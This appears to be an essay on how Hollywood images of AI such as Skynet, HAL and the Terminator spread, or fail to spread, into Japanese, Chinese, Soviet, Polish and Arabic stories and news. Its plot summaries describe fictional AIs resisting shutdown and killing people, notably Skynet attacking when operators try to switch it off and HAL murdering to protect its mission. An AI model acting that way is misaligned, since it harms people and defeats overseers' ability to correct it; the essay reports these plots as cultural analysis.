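# The Spread of Hollywood AI Imagery into Non-English Stories and News

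## The films, the terms and the evidence of borrowing

Writers and editors working in English draw on a small set of films for images of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), all from American studios. A stock reference is a film name, character or picture that serves as shorthand for AI, such as "Skynet" in a headline or a metal skull with red eyes above an article on AI safety. The same references turn up in other languages, but it is much less clear how common they are there, how they arrive and what readers take them to mean. Hollywood may supply most of the world's images of AI, or writers in other traditions may have kept their own. There may also be local reworking, in which writers give an imported image a plot, moral or target from their own culture.

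An AI narrative is any story, invented or factual, about what intelligent machines are and will do, so a newspaper's forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment counts as one. A trope is a recurring element within such stories, such as the machine that turns on its makers.

### The films

In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, the American military has entrusted its defences to Skynet, a computer network built by Cyberdyne Systems. Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. When the survivors are close to victory, it sends a robot back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before he is born. This robot, the T-800, is a metal skeleton under living flesh. The 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, gave the day of the attack its name and explained that Skynet attacked because its operators had panicked and tried to switch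 it off. Skynet has no body and hardly ever appears on screen, so an editor who wants to illustrate it has to use the T-800 instead.

HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, has a calm voice and a red camera lens but no body. HotHardware's *Open the Refrigerator Door, HAL* explains to readers who missed the reference that HAL commits murder to protect its mission. *The Matrix* begins after the machines have won and shut humanity inside a simulated world. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, groups it with *The Terminator* as a film that portrays AI as an existential threat.

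The fullest description of the English-language habit is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. It reports that many British news outlets favour images of the Terminator for stories about AI safety. Its explanation is largely economic. Studios approve films that resemble past successes, and newsrooms short of time and money pick from a stock of familiar, sensational pictures. In *Global AI Narratives*, a 2018 slide presentation from the Leverhulme Centre, the researchers complained of being really tired of Terminator pictures.

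This is expert testimony, though, from four workshops in 2017 and 2018 where more than 150 people discussed AI stories. The Royal Society listed a proper study of media coverage among the research still to do. It also limited its scope to the English-speaking West. Its main remark about anywhere else is that people in Japan most often use Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, to portray an intelligent machine, and it gives no count for that either.

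### Eight hopes and fears

For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, two members of the same team, Cave and Dihal (2019), surveyed about 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
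| Ease: machines take over the drudgery | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires, for instance as a perfect friend | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others, for instance through smarter weapons | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Control links each pair. The plot of *The Terminator* follows the bottom row, since the military acquires a weapon to use against its rivals and the weapon then attacks everyone.

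The 300 works were mostly in English. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), describe the eight as "Anglophone Western" narratives. The label slightly oversimplifies, because the original paper also cites a Czech play and a Greek epic, but it fits most of the material. A survey that asks people in another country about these eight stories can therefore measure how many people know each one, but it cannot discover a ninth story that English lacks.

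### Four things a writer can borrow

Diffusion is the spread of a trope or reference from one language or culture to another. A writer can borrow a name, a picture, a plot, or the judgement that AI is dangerous without borrowing the others.

A Japanese company called Cyberdyne makes a robotic suit, the Hybrid Assistive Limb (HAL), that helps people with disabilities to walk. Sensors monitor the electric signals that the brain sends to the muscles, and the suit anticipates and supports the wearer's movement, the Taipei Times (2010) reported. Both names seem to come from films about dangerous machines. Cyberdyne is the maker of Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and HAL is the murderous computer in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The fear in those films did not carry over with the names. *A philanthropist with a vision*, a profile of the inventor by the German broadcaster DW, says that the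 Japanese know and love horror stories about artificial life but associate robots mainly with something positive.

Artists can borrow an image without borrowing its story. In 1949 Osamu Tezuka, the Japanese artist who created Astro Boy, published a comic called *Metropolis*, the title of Fritz Lang's German silent film of 1926. Tezuka had not seen the film, but according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Tezuka Osamu*, he had read an illustrated article about it. The blog Ani-Gamers (2010) quotes his recollection that he "didn't even know what it was about" and had worked from one publicity shot of the female robot's birth. He made up his own story around that picture. In 2001 the director Rintaro adapted the comic into an animated film and put Lang's city back in, including a giant tower that Tezuka had never drawn. Anyone who compared only the two films would infer a direct borrowing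 and miss the comic in between. The foreign source they found for this Japanese robot story would also be German, with no connection to Hollywood.

The best case of a borrowed plot is older than any of the films. Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.* is set on an island where a factory makes artificial workers, the first characters in literature to be called "robots". *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024) summarises the plot. Humans stop working and then stop having children, and governments raise robot armies. The robots organise, issue a manifesto that declares humanity their enemy, and kill everyone except one builder, who respects manual labour. *Karel Čapek* (Holý, 2018), a Czech study guide to the play, quotes Čapek calling it in effect a conversion of the golem legend into modern form. In that Jewish legend, which storytellers have set in Prague since the nineteenth century, a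 rabbi shapes a servant out of clay and brings it to life with magic letters. The servant obeys and protects the ghetto until it goes into a rage, and the rabbi has to destroy it. Čapek kept the servant that runs wild, but he dropped the name, the clay and the magic, and changed the ending so that the makers do not regain control.

Judgements are the hardest of the four to trace. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a sample of the British public how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 people answered. Of these, 7.7% expressed anxiety unprompted, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. People can evidently think AI dangerous without citing a film, but the survey doesn't show whether a film gave them the idea years earlier. Because all the respondents lived in Britain, it also doesn't show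 whether the judgement spreads between languages.

### Why likeness does not prove borrowing

A Russian or Korean novel of the 1990s in which robots rise against their owners may owe the revolt to Čapek's *R.U.R.*, directly or through other works, rather than to *The Terminator*. Translators had put the play into some thirty languages by 1923. Arnošt Dvořák, one of its hostile first critics, had expected it to spread. Holý quotes him calling it brilliant kitsch that would soon be in German, perhaps in English too, and would march in triumph through the theatres of Europe. Cameron could also have taken the revolt from Čapek, and the Royal Society lists his film among the many retellings of Čapek's story of rebellion. The Royal Society also points to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for stories in which a creation rises against its human maker. When two works share a source,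 it can easily look as if one borrowed from the other.

*R.U.R.* also shows that the direction of borrowing can be misread, since a reader who knew nothing of the play's history might well take it for an import. The word "robot" is usually traced to the Czech *robota*, forced labour or drudgery, and Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef. But Bolton points out that it first appears in the play's English subtitle, *Rossum's Universal Robots*, so it would have felt foreign, English or American, to a Czech reader of 1920. The factory's director even sits at an "American-style" desk.

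The rest of Čapek's play did not spread intact with the word "robot". His robots are organic, mixed in vats from a substance that behaves like living matter, and in the 1930s he was still protesting that he had never meant machines of sheet metal and cogwheels. Holý reads the robots as a criticism of people, either as the product of an economy driven only by profit or as an image of revolutionary terror, rather than as the outside threat to civilisation common in later science fiction. Many later writers have kept Čapek's uprising but dropped that criticism entirely.

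Similar stories may also arise without borrowing. The Royal Society gives reasons why storytellers in general would imagine similar machines. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world makes a dull one. Film and television need bodies for actors to play. People imagine machines doing human work and so give them human shape. None of these reasons is specific to English. A servant stronger than its master readily suggests a revolt, so two authors who have never heard of each other may both write one. Convergence, in which AI narratives in different languages grow more alike over time, can also have a cause outside fiction, because journalists in many countries now cover the same companies and products.

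Better evidence comes in four kinds, which vary in strength. The clearest is a named film. If a Spanish columnist writes that a new system is "like Skynet in *Terminator*", the reference needs no further proof. The word "Skynet" alone is weaker evidence, because it is also the name of a British military satellite system, a Royal Mail airmail network and a Russian regional airline. A researcher who only counts the word in newspapers will include some of these unrelated uses.

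Where no one names a film, a distinctive detail can be evidence of borrowing. A revolt is too common to count, but a killer sent back in time to prevent a birth is distinctive enough, as is a computer whose only face is a red lens. Timing is mostly useful for ruling out borrowing. A work from before 1984 cannot have borrowed from *The Terminator*, whereas a later one may have, provided its author had some way of knowing the film. Both detail and timing suggest borrowing in the Soviet film *Loss of Sensation* (1935), whose robots bear the letters "R.U.R.", the title of Čapek's play from fifteen years earlier. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The letters show where the name came from, but the film is not a version of the play. It adapts *Iron Riot*, a 1929 Ukrainian novel by Volodymyr Vladko about an engineer who hopes that robots will make goods so cheap that capitalism collapses.

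The remaining kind of evidence is an author's own account, which is the best available for Čapek and Tezuka. Such accounts often reach the public through journalists, however, and journalists can disagree. DW reports that the inventor of the Japanese robot suit HAL named it after Kubrick's computer, the Taipei Times calls the shared name a coincidence, and HotHardware guesses that the company, Cyberdyne, chose both names on purpose. Coincidence is possible, since "HAL" is short for "Hybrid Assistive Limb", and "cyber" and "dyne" (a unit of force) are natural parts for a robotics firm's name. But deliberate borrowing is more likely, because luck is a much weaker explanation for two matches on one product with two of the most famous killer computers in cinema, and DW's version comes from a profile of the inventor.

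### Training text and priors

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of documents, called its training text. Its developers then tune it as an assistant. From the training text it picks up a prior about AI, meaning its default assumptions about AI before a prompt tells it otherwise. If a user asks in Portuguese for a story about a computer that runs a hospital and gives no further instructions, the prior influences whether the computer heals the patients or locks them in. Researchers have begun to test how strongly stories in the training text shape this prior by varying the portrayals of AI that models are trained on. The spread of Hollywood imagery matters for language models because text in other languages can widen a model's picture of AI only if it contains something that the English text does not.

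## The case that Hollywood supplies the world's picture of AI

In *Imagining AI*, a collection of essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, Cave and Dihal (2023) write that "Hollywood narratives dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond". The Royal Society's work in Britain gives some support to the claim about the English-speaking West. The words "and beyond" extend the claim to most of the world's population without naming a country or a language.

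*Imagining AI* starts from the premise that Hollywood dominates, but Cave and Dihal meant the book to draw attention to other traditions, since people in many cultures imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. Its chapters range from Soviet robots to Brazilian Afrofuturism. An earlier project started from a similar premise. In 2018 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence won a $229,960 grant to collect AI stories from neglected regions, because the applicants thought the United States and Europe dominated academic and policy discussion of AI. Since dominance has mostly been assumed, anyone who wants to defend the claim has to look elsewhere for evidence.

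A good defence of this view starts with supply. American films reach nearly every country, and publishers translate far more out of English than into it. American companies also build many of the best-known AI systems, so much of the news about AI starts in the United States. A scriptwriter in Cairo or a picture editor in Warsaw who needs a thinking machine on a short deadline can therefore find an English-language one with a name, a face and a plot that the audience already knows. Inventing another takes time, and the audience may not recognise it. The Royal Society gives this explanation for British newsrooms, and the defence extends it to other countries. The explanation holds even if writers don't prefer Hollywood's machines, as long as they are short of time.

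### Films, books and news

American films accounted for an estimated 52% of the world's cinema admissions in 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026). Their share outside North America must be lower, because the total includes the home audience, which bought 780 million of the year's 4.98 billion tickets. In Europe, including Britain and Ireland, American films' share was 62%. Sixteen of Europe's twenty most-seen titles were American franchise films, according to Edmery's *Film Market Trends 2025* (2026).

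European films took another 31% of European admissions, but 70% of those tickets were for films from the viewer's own country. Films from other European countries therefore took roughly 9% of all admissions, less than a sixth of the American share. A film that both a Pole and a Portuguese person have seen will usually be American.

Books also move mostly from English into other languages. In 1999 the sociologist Johan Heilbron described translation as a world system with English at the core and most languages at the periphery, where they take in many foreign books and send out few. He estimated that 50 to 70% of the translations published on the European continent came from English. Rüdiger Wischenbart Content and Consulting's *The ThinkPub Report "Books in Translation"* (2026) arrived at the same range for most of the continent, according to Publishers Weekly's *In Europe's Translation Markets,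 English Dominates, Japanese Grows, AI Disrupts*. The report's press release describes the English share as growing but warns that comparable statistics are often incomplete.

English-language publishing also affects which stories from other languages spread. Publishers hardly ever translate directly between small languages such as Slovenian and Bulgarian, and often work from an English version instead. A Slovenian robot story may therefore need an English-language publisher before it can reach Bulgarian readers, while an American one needs only a Bulgarian translator.

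Little is translated into English. The translation scholar Anthony Pym accepts that translations make up only 2 to 4% of the books published in the United States or Britain, against 15 to 18% in France and about 25% in Italy and Spain in reports from 1985 to 1992. But he argues that such rates can't be used to judge how open or hegemonic a culture is. Size explains some of the difference, because publishers in a language with many writers can fill more of their lists with original work. In the 2026 study, translations were about 12 to 15% of new books in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and typically 20 to 40% in markets with fewer than ten million speakers. Translation out of English matters more to the Hollywood argument than translation into it, and Pym doesn't dispute that English supplies a good deal of what other languages translate.

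English can dominate translation without dominating reading. If 12 to 15% of new titles in a large market are translations, and 50 to 70% of those come from English, then translations from English make up 6 to 11% of new titles. The same calculation gives 10 to 28% in the smaller markets. These counts cover every kind of book, and nobody has published a separate count for stories about intelligent machines.

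As for news, The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index that American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Each big release is a story, and a reporter in Jakarta or São Paulo will often have to start from an English announcement. This part of the case is getting weaker, though, because journalists now also have plenty of AI news that starts in Chinese. China's count had doubled in a year, and in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

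News agencies are a second channel for this imagery. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2026) studied 724 online articles about AI from 26 English-speaking African countries. African journalists, news organisations and other contributors wrote about 29% of the articles, while the agency AFP supplied 15% and Reuters 6%, Daily Maverick (2025) reported. Agency copy can carry film references, as syndicated stories about "Skynet Day" did. But these African outlets publish in English, so they can use foreign copy more easily than outlets that must translate it. Neither agency is American, either. AFP has its headquarters in Paris and Reuters in London.

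### Imported and local machines in the Middle East and North Africa

Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to the Middle East and North Africa in *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines*. They held a workshop in Cairo in October 2019, in English and Arabic, and reviewed the literature on how people in the region imagine AI. They concluded that most AI stories there come from the West, through films and series such as *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and that these crowd out local productions, which have much less money.

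The report cites no viewing figures or survey for this claim. Yasser Bahjatt, a Saudi entrepreneur and science fiction novelist, told the Cairo workshop that most people think of robots when they hear "AI" because science fiction has shaped their imagination. His examples were the Terminator, the Borg from *Star Trek* and the Cylons from *Battlestar Galactica*. The report names the same three titles, so its evidence on this point may consist largely of his testimony. He is well placed to comment, but his own novels compete with those imports.

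The report is better on why local stories are scarce. Science fiction is a niche genre in Arabic, and its writers have felt pressure to adopt the forms of high literature to be taken seriously. The Egyptian Society for Science Fiction, whose publications include stories of AI in revolt, started in 2012 without institutional support. In Saudi Arabia, the religious police investigated Bahjatt's own bestseller, *HWJN*, for promoting witchcraft before bookshops could sell it again. The scarcity doesn't imply a lack of imagination, since a story in the *Thousand and One Nights* has a brass horseman that directs travellers to a lost city, and three brothers in medieval Baghdad wrote a book describing nearly a hundred self-moving machines. Dihal and colleagues do not claim that today's stories descend directly from these.

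The report's main modern example is *Al Nihaya* ("The End"), an Egyptian television series set in Jerusalem in 2120. The hero, Zain, is a cyborg, and the report describes "heavy-handed references" to *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars*. But in the series the United States has broken up and fallen into chaos, and Arab states have fought a successful war to liberate Jerusalem, a history unlikely to have come from an American studio. *Al Nihaya* supports the view that Egyptian producers borrow Hollywood's machines, but gives much less support to the idea that they also borrow its story.

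Japan also supplies the region with images of robots. Arabic channels have broadcast many Japanese animated series, most famously *Grendizer*, and Dihal and colleagues consider Japan's influence perhaps as important as the West's. They write that Japanese stories tend to show machines as friends and helpers and focus less on rebellion. *Grendizer* is an awkward example because its giant robot has a pilot and no mind of its own. Still, Egyptian children in the 1980s had more than one foreign model of a robot to draw on. European readers also have access to Japanese stories. In France, Japanese was the source of 19.9% of translated titles in 2024, second only to English, largely because of manga.

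The report concludes that stories about AI matter in the region, but that their influence is less explicit than in the English-speaking world, and that researchers have to look for it in start-ups and online communities as well as in novels, films and newspapers. This counts against the dominance claim, because if Hollywood had simply taken over the region's picture of AI, its traces should have been among the easiest things to find.

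### Silicon Valley's own story

Some critics think that the story AI companies tell about their own products has replaced films as the main import from the United States. In that story, AI will benefit all of humanity and every country's task is to adopt it quickly. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talked of moving toward "the best world ever". Farah Ghazal, a researcher at the American University in Cairo, argued at the 2019 workshop that most of the dominant writing on AI comes from the West and that its recurring themes are optimism and steady progress. Dihal and colleagues see the results in the Gulf, where governments hire Western designers for flagship projects such as Dubai's Museum of the Future and aim much of their publicity at English speakers.

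This variant fits the African news better than Hollywood does. More than a third of the articles that Nkoala and colleagues collected ran in technology sections. The coverage mostly presented AI as a practical tool that solves problems and creates economic opportunities, which would lead readers to expect a useful product rather than a war with machines. Jobs, inequality and cultural values were largely missing.

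Journalists elsewhere seem more critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found much fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more nuance and criticism than they had expected. The sample is small, with only one newspaper per country, and the period ends less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Even so, the Dutch and Brazilian papers evidently did more than repeat press releases.

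A more radical version of the case is that AI systems themselves carry an American outlook abroad. An artist in Cyprus has built a game around this idea. In the game, Western AI companies have colonised the player's home town, and the player has to map it by asking real chatbots and image generators to describe and draw it. Thirty-three people played between November 2024 and January 2026. One player who typed prompts in Greek got pictures of hamburgers. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the generated images represented their local reality, 31 players gave a 3 or less, including 16 who gave a 1. When the artist asked whose view of Cyprus the systems had presented, players most often named a tourist's (15 answers), followed by a Western, American or white one (9).

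These answers are about how AI systems depict Cyprus, so they reveal little about Cypriots' own views of AI. The players had also just spent a session resisting a colonial invasion by AI companies, which probably made their answers less generous. The game may be better evidence against the variant than for it, because its maker took Silicon Valley's promise to humanity and wrote a story in which the company is the villain.

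The Hollywood and Silicon Valley accounts also imply different pictures of AI. Of Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears, American companies mainly spread the hopes, while American studios mainly spread the fears. Both accounts could be true at once. But a critic who says that "the American picture of AI" dominates a country should specify which picture, because a government that has absorbed the hopes will subsidise data centres, while one that has absorbed the fears might ban them.

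### Tickets sold and images used

The supply argument is weakest in Asia. The European Audiovisual Observatory estimates that domestic films took 90% of the Indian market in 2025, 76% of the Japanese and 74% of the Chinese. Official Chinese figures reported by CGTN (2026) put the domestic share higher, at nearly 80% (41.3 billion of 51.8 billion yuan). American films' share of world admissions also fell from 63% in 2019 to 52% in 2025, while Asian films' share rose from 27% to 36%. *Global Cinema Attendance Inches Up, But the Recovery Belongs to Asia* (Abbatescianni, 2026), a report from the launch of the figures, put the American share in Japan at 20%, down from a pre-pandemic average of 39%.

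Market share is a poor measure of how widely Hollywood's AI imagery spreads, because most American films have nothing to do with AI. The three most popular films in Europe in 2025 were *Minecraft*, *Lilo & Stitch* and *Zootopia 2*. According to Gower Street, *Zootopia 2*, a cartoon about animal police officers, had taken $570 million in China by the end of December, more than any earlier American film except *Avengers: Endgame*.

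Ticket sales can also understate Hollywood's influence, because a country that buys few tickets to American films can still get its image of a killer computer from one of them. American films did badly in Japan, where the most successful, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, came sixth in the annual chart published by Screen Daily (2026). It earned $33.6 million, against $248.7 million for the top film, the Japanese animation *Demon Slayer*. The villain of *The Final Reckoning* is a rogue AI that tries to seize the world's nuclear arsenals, a plot much like that of *The Terminator*.

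A more basic problem is that ticket sales do not show whether a film affects how its viewers think about AI. British audiences have been able to watch *The Terminator* in their own language for four decades, yet hardly anyone in Cave and colleagues' British survey mentioned it when describing AI. The film may have influenced them anyway, but box-office figures cannot show that. To find out, researchers need to look at what people write and say, or survey them about which stories they know.

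There is some evidence that elites outside the English-speaking world draw on English-language stories when they think about AI. Dihal and colleagues point out that France's national AI strategy refers to English-language science fiction, even though the French government is famously protective of its own cinema. But this is a single document by an elite who read English, and it doesn't show how a French nurse or bus driver pictures the technology.

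Defenders of the Hollywood view answer the box-office objection by pointing out that annual figures measure what people watched last year, while the images in question come from much older films that audiences have since seen again on television, on video and online. Losing cinema audiences in Asia now would not make people forget the T-800. Domestic hits also tend to earn little abroad. The Chinese animation *Ne Zha 2* was the most successful film in the world in 2025, but Screen Daily puts its takings in China alone at $2.21 billion, nearly its whole worldwide total. India, Japan and China each have their own favourites, and a writer who wants an image that works in all three may still need an American one. Japanese animation is the most likely exception, since *Demon Slayer* took about €690 million worldwide and Japanese studios now plan for foreign audiences.

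Proponents can also point out that a domestic production may itself carry the imported image. *Al Nihaya* would count as Egyptian in any table of market shares, despite its cyborg hero. This is probably their best reply, because it means the popularity of local films, otherwise an objection to their view, could be one way the image spreads. But if a series about the liberation of Jerusalem counts as Hollywood's picture of AI because its hero is a cyborg, then almost any robot story made since 1984 would count as well, and no evidence could contradict the view. To keep it testable, proponents have to say which parts of a story came from Hollywood. In *Al Nihaya*, those are the cyborg and some of the scenery, while the politics are Egyptian.

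## The case that other traditions keep their own picture of AI

People who think that other traditions kept their own picture of AI need examples of fictional machines that did not come from Hollywood. The easiest evidence is that writers in Japan, China, the Soviet Union and Poland had published stories about artificial people and thinking machines before *The Terminator* came out in 1984. Many of these machines also do things that HAL and Skynet never do. Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* has at least one chapter on each of the four countries.

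### Japan

Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* dates from 1952. In The Story Museum in Oxford's summary of the plot, a roboticist called Dr Tenma loses his son and builds a robot, Astro, with the boy's looks and memories. When he realises that the robot will never grow up, he sells it to a circus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Astro Boy as role model*, and another scientist rescues it. Astro then fights dangerous humans, robots and aliens, and leads a revolution to give robots the same standing as people. So Japan's most famous robot story contains a robot uprising, but the uprising is a campaign for civil rights and the reader is on the robots' side. Frederik Schodt, who wrote a book about the series, told the Los Angeles Times that it addressed racial discrimination in the United States and discrimination in Japan. In one story, Astro protects Vietnamese villagers from American bombers.

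*Doraemon* followed in 1969. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* names it and *Astro Boy* as the two cartoons that significantly influenced how the Japanese see robots and AI. Doraemon is a robot cat from the twenty-second century. The descendants of a lazy schoolboy called Nobita send it back in time to improve him, because the mess he makes of his life has left them poor. It lends him gadgets, which he usually misuses. Doraemon is closer to a tutor than to the robot in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), an assassin also sent back in time to change a family's history.

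Koji Fukada's film *Sayonara* (2015) is a more recent example. After a nuclear disaster, a sick young woman waits to die in the company of a robot that reads her poems. Geminoid F, a real android from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory, played the robot. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, contrast the film with *The Terminator* and *Her*, and quote an American critic who found *Sayonara* "dreary". They suggest that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surrounding world and in control of it, while people in East Asia tend to see the two as connected, so that a machine with feelings is less of a threat. In their survey, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to connect with it. But this explanation is still a conjecture when applied to a Japanese film, because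 the survey had no Japanese group and asked about people's ideal AI rather than about stories.

Japanese engineering offers a more specific source for a robot like the one in *Sayonara*. According to White and Katsuno's *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022), the Japanese words for intelligence (*chinō*) and mind (*kokoro*) refer to the heart as much as to the brain. When the scientific literature on AI reached Japan in the 1960s, researchers there already connected intelligence with emotion and thought that intelligence needed a body. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University began a programme of "emotional engineering" in 1970, while the corresponding American field, affective computing, took its name from a 1995 working paper. A bodiless, unfeeling AI like Skynet would have been an unlikely product of this Japanese tradition.

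### China

The oldest of these machines appears in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book traditionally dated to the fifth or fourth century BC, though many scholars date the surviving text some seven centuries later. A craftsman called Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that walks, sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man. When it winks at the royal concubines at the end of the show, the king is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi, who hurriedly takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king then tries removing its organs, and finds that it cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. He is delighted, and wonders whether human skill can equal that of the Creator.

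The machine's only offence is flirting, and the king ends up admiring its maker. The Chinese writers Tong Enzheng and Pan Haitian retold the story as science fiction in 1982 and 1998, and Yan Wu's history of AI in Chinese science fiction, in *Imagining AI*, starts in the period the *Liezi* supposedly dates from. But Tong and Pan already knew what a robot was, so they may have used the old tale to give a modern idea a Chinese setting. The tale may not be Chinese in origin. In the 1940s the scholar Ji Xianlin argued that the *Liezi* took it from an Indian Buddhist story, available in Chinese translation from 285 AD, in which a mechanical man flirts with a queen.

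Recent Chinese fiction draws on many sources besides Hollywood. Xia Jia's story "Goodnight, Melancholy" (2015) alternates between a depressed woman, whose household robots help her face the world again, and the English mathematician Alan Turing, who confides in a conversation program of his own. In both halves, the machines are company for lonely people. The story's foreign inspiration comes from the history of computing.

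Some apparent borrowings from Hollywood may also have a Chinese origin. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) states that China's surveillance network is named Skynet, "without irony, after the fictional network from the Terminator films". The Chinese name is *Tianwang*, "heaven's net", and a famous line in the *Daodejing*, the founding text of Daoism, describes heaven's net as wide-meshed but letting nothing through. The police could easily have taken the name from that line rather than from the films.

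### The Soviet Union and Poland

Soviet children had their own robot boy in Yevgeny Veltistov's *Elektronik, the Boy from the Suitcase* (1964). Professor Gromov builds a robot that looks exactly like Sergei Syroezhkin, a schoolboy whose photograph he has seen in a magazine. The robot runs away and meets Sergei, who gets it to go to school in his place. It turns out to be a much better pupil, and Sergei begins to worry that nobody needs him. In *The Adventures of Elektronik*, a television film that made the character famous around 1980, criminals also try to get hold of the robot for a robbery. Elektronik mostly wants to become human, and the danger comes from the people who would misuse him.

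Elektronik and Astro are both manufactured boys who lose their makers and look for a place among real children. So is Pinocchio, the wooden puppet in Carlo Collodi's Italian story of 1883. Tezuka admired Walt Disney and drew a comic version of Disney's *Pinocchio* in 1952, the year of *Astro Boy*. If the puppet helped inspire the robot, Astro owes something to an American studio. Tezuka created Astro decades before *The Terminator*, but that doesn't rule out Hollywood's influence on him.

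*Golem XIV*, which the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published in full in 1981, offers the best comparison with Skynet. In it, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth refuses to do the work because it has become intelligent enough to find war and geopolitics trivial beside questions about the nature of existence. It moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures scientists on evolution and the limits of the human mind, and eventually it stops talking to people. Lem took the name from the Jewish legend that Čapek had also used, but his golem neither obeys its makers nor turns on them. He started from the same situation as Cameron, three years earlier, but his computer lectures humanity for a while instead of treating it as a threat, as Skynet does.

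Lem also explored such machines in his philosophical book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which Bogna Konior's chapter in *Imagining AI* discusses. *Soviet scientific programme on AI* reports that historians have found that Soviet computer scientists rejected purely mechanistic conceptions in favour of a more holistic and humanistic approach, though these historians also stress how much ideas circulated between countries.

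### AI in politics

Most public talk about AI is nonfiction, and people may hear about the technology mainly from ministers, companies and campaigners, who don't need to draw on films. Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024) examines the main claims about AI in public debate in El Salvador, Brazil, Turkey, Sudan and India. Its researchers expected governments and companies to present AI as a tool for progress and efficiency, but found little optimism outside Turkey. There, the ruling party, the opposition and even the football federation described AI as unbiased and able to solve many of the country's problems.

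Brazilians were arguing about a bill to regulate AI. The left-wing government and parts of civil society wanted Brazil to lead the world in regulation, as they felt it had with its 2014 internet law. Conservatives wanted rules that would give businesses security, and economic liberals thought rules would hold back innovation. In India the debate took off in November 2023 after a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) of the actor Rashmika Mandanna, and later moved on to elections. In Sudan's civil war, the army said a rival commander was dead and a video of him was AI-generated. The army lost credibility when the commander appeared in public with several African leaders. In El Salvador the researchers found no important narrative about AI, because the debate about data there focused mostly on cryptocurrency and privacy.

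None of these thirteen narratives from four countries is about machines that turn on their makers. The fears are about faked videos, stolen elections and bad laws. This is good evidence that politicians can argue about AI at length without referring to *The Terminator*. It is weaker evidence that films have no influence, since a researcher summarising political parties' positions has little reason to record a joke about Skynet. Global Voices also chose five countries where democracy was under threat, and came to AI through a project on data and government, which probably made politics more prominent than it would be in, say, a newspaper's technology pages.

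Talk about AI can draw nothing from films and still be similar across countries. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces a special issue in which Diletta Fabiani studied the Japanese government's statements on AI between 2021 and 2024. Officials presented AI as inevitable, disruptive and a field of international competition, much as other governments do. Their hope that AI would make up for an ageing and shrinking population was more distinctively Japanese. Fabiani concluded that the enthusiasm came mainly from the government rather than the public. In the same issue, Yi Yang found Chinese technology workers answering their employers' grand statements about AI with satire.

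### The trouble with chosen examples

An obvious weakness of the case from fiction is that Astro Boy, Doraemon and Elektronik were chosen because they differ from Skynet. Someone with the opposite theory could fill a list just as easily. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, also wrote the *Future* volume of the comic *Phoenix* (1967–68), in which computers govern humanity's last cities and a quarrel between two of them starts a nuclear war that wipes out the human race. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* lists "deep scepticism towards science and civilization" among the main features of his work. In Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4* (1959), a forecasting computer simulates its own inventor, and the simulation arranges his death. In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer develops self-copying metal crabs as a weapon, and they eventually kill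 him. The title of Anton Pervushin's chapter on Soviet science fiction in *Imagining AI* includes both "the evil robot" and "the funny robot".

The same trick works on the United States. A critic who knew only R2-D2 and WALL-E would conclude that Americans adore robots.

These hostile machines count heavily against the idea that Japanese or Soviet stories have friendly machines where American ones have killers. But they support the idea that writers there could imagine a killer computer without Cameron's help, since Tezuka's war appeared seventeen years before Skynet's.

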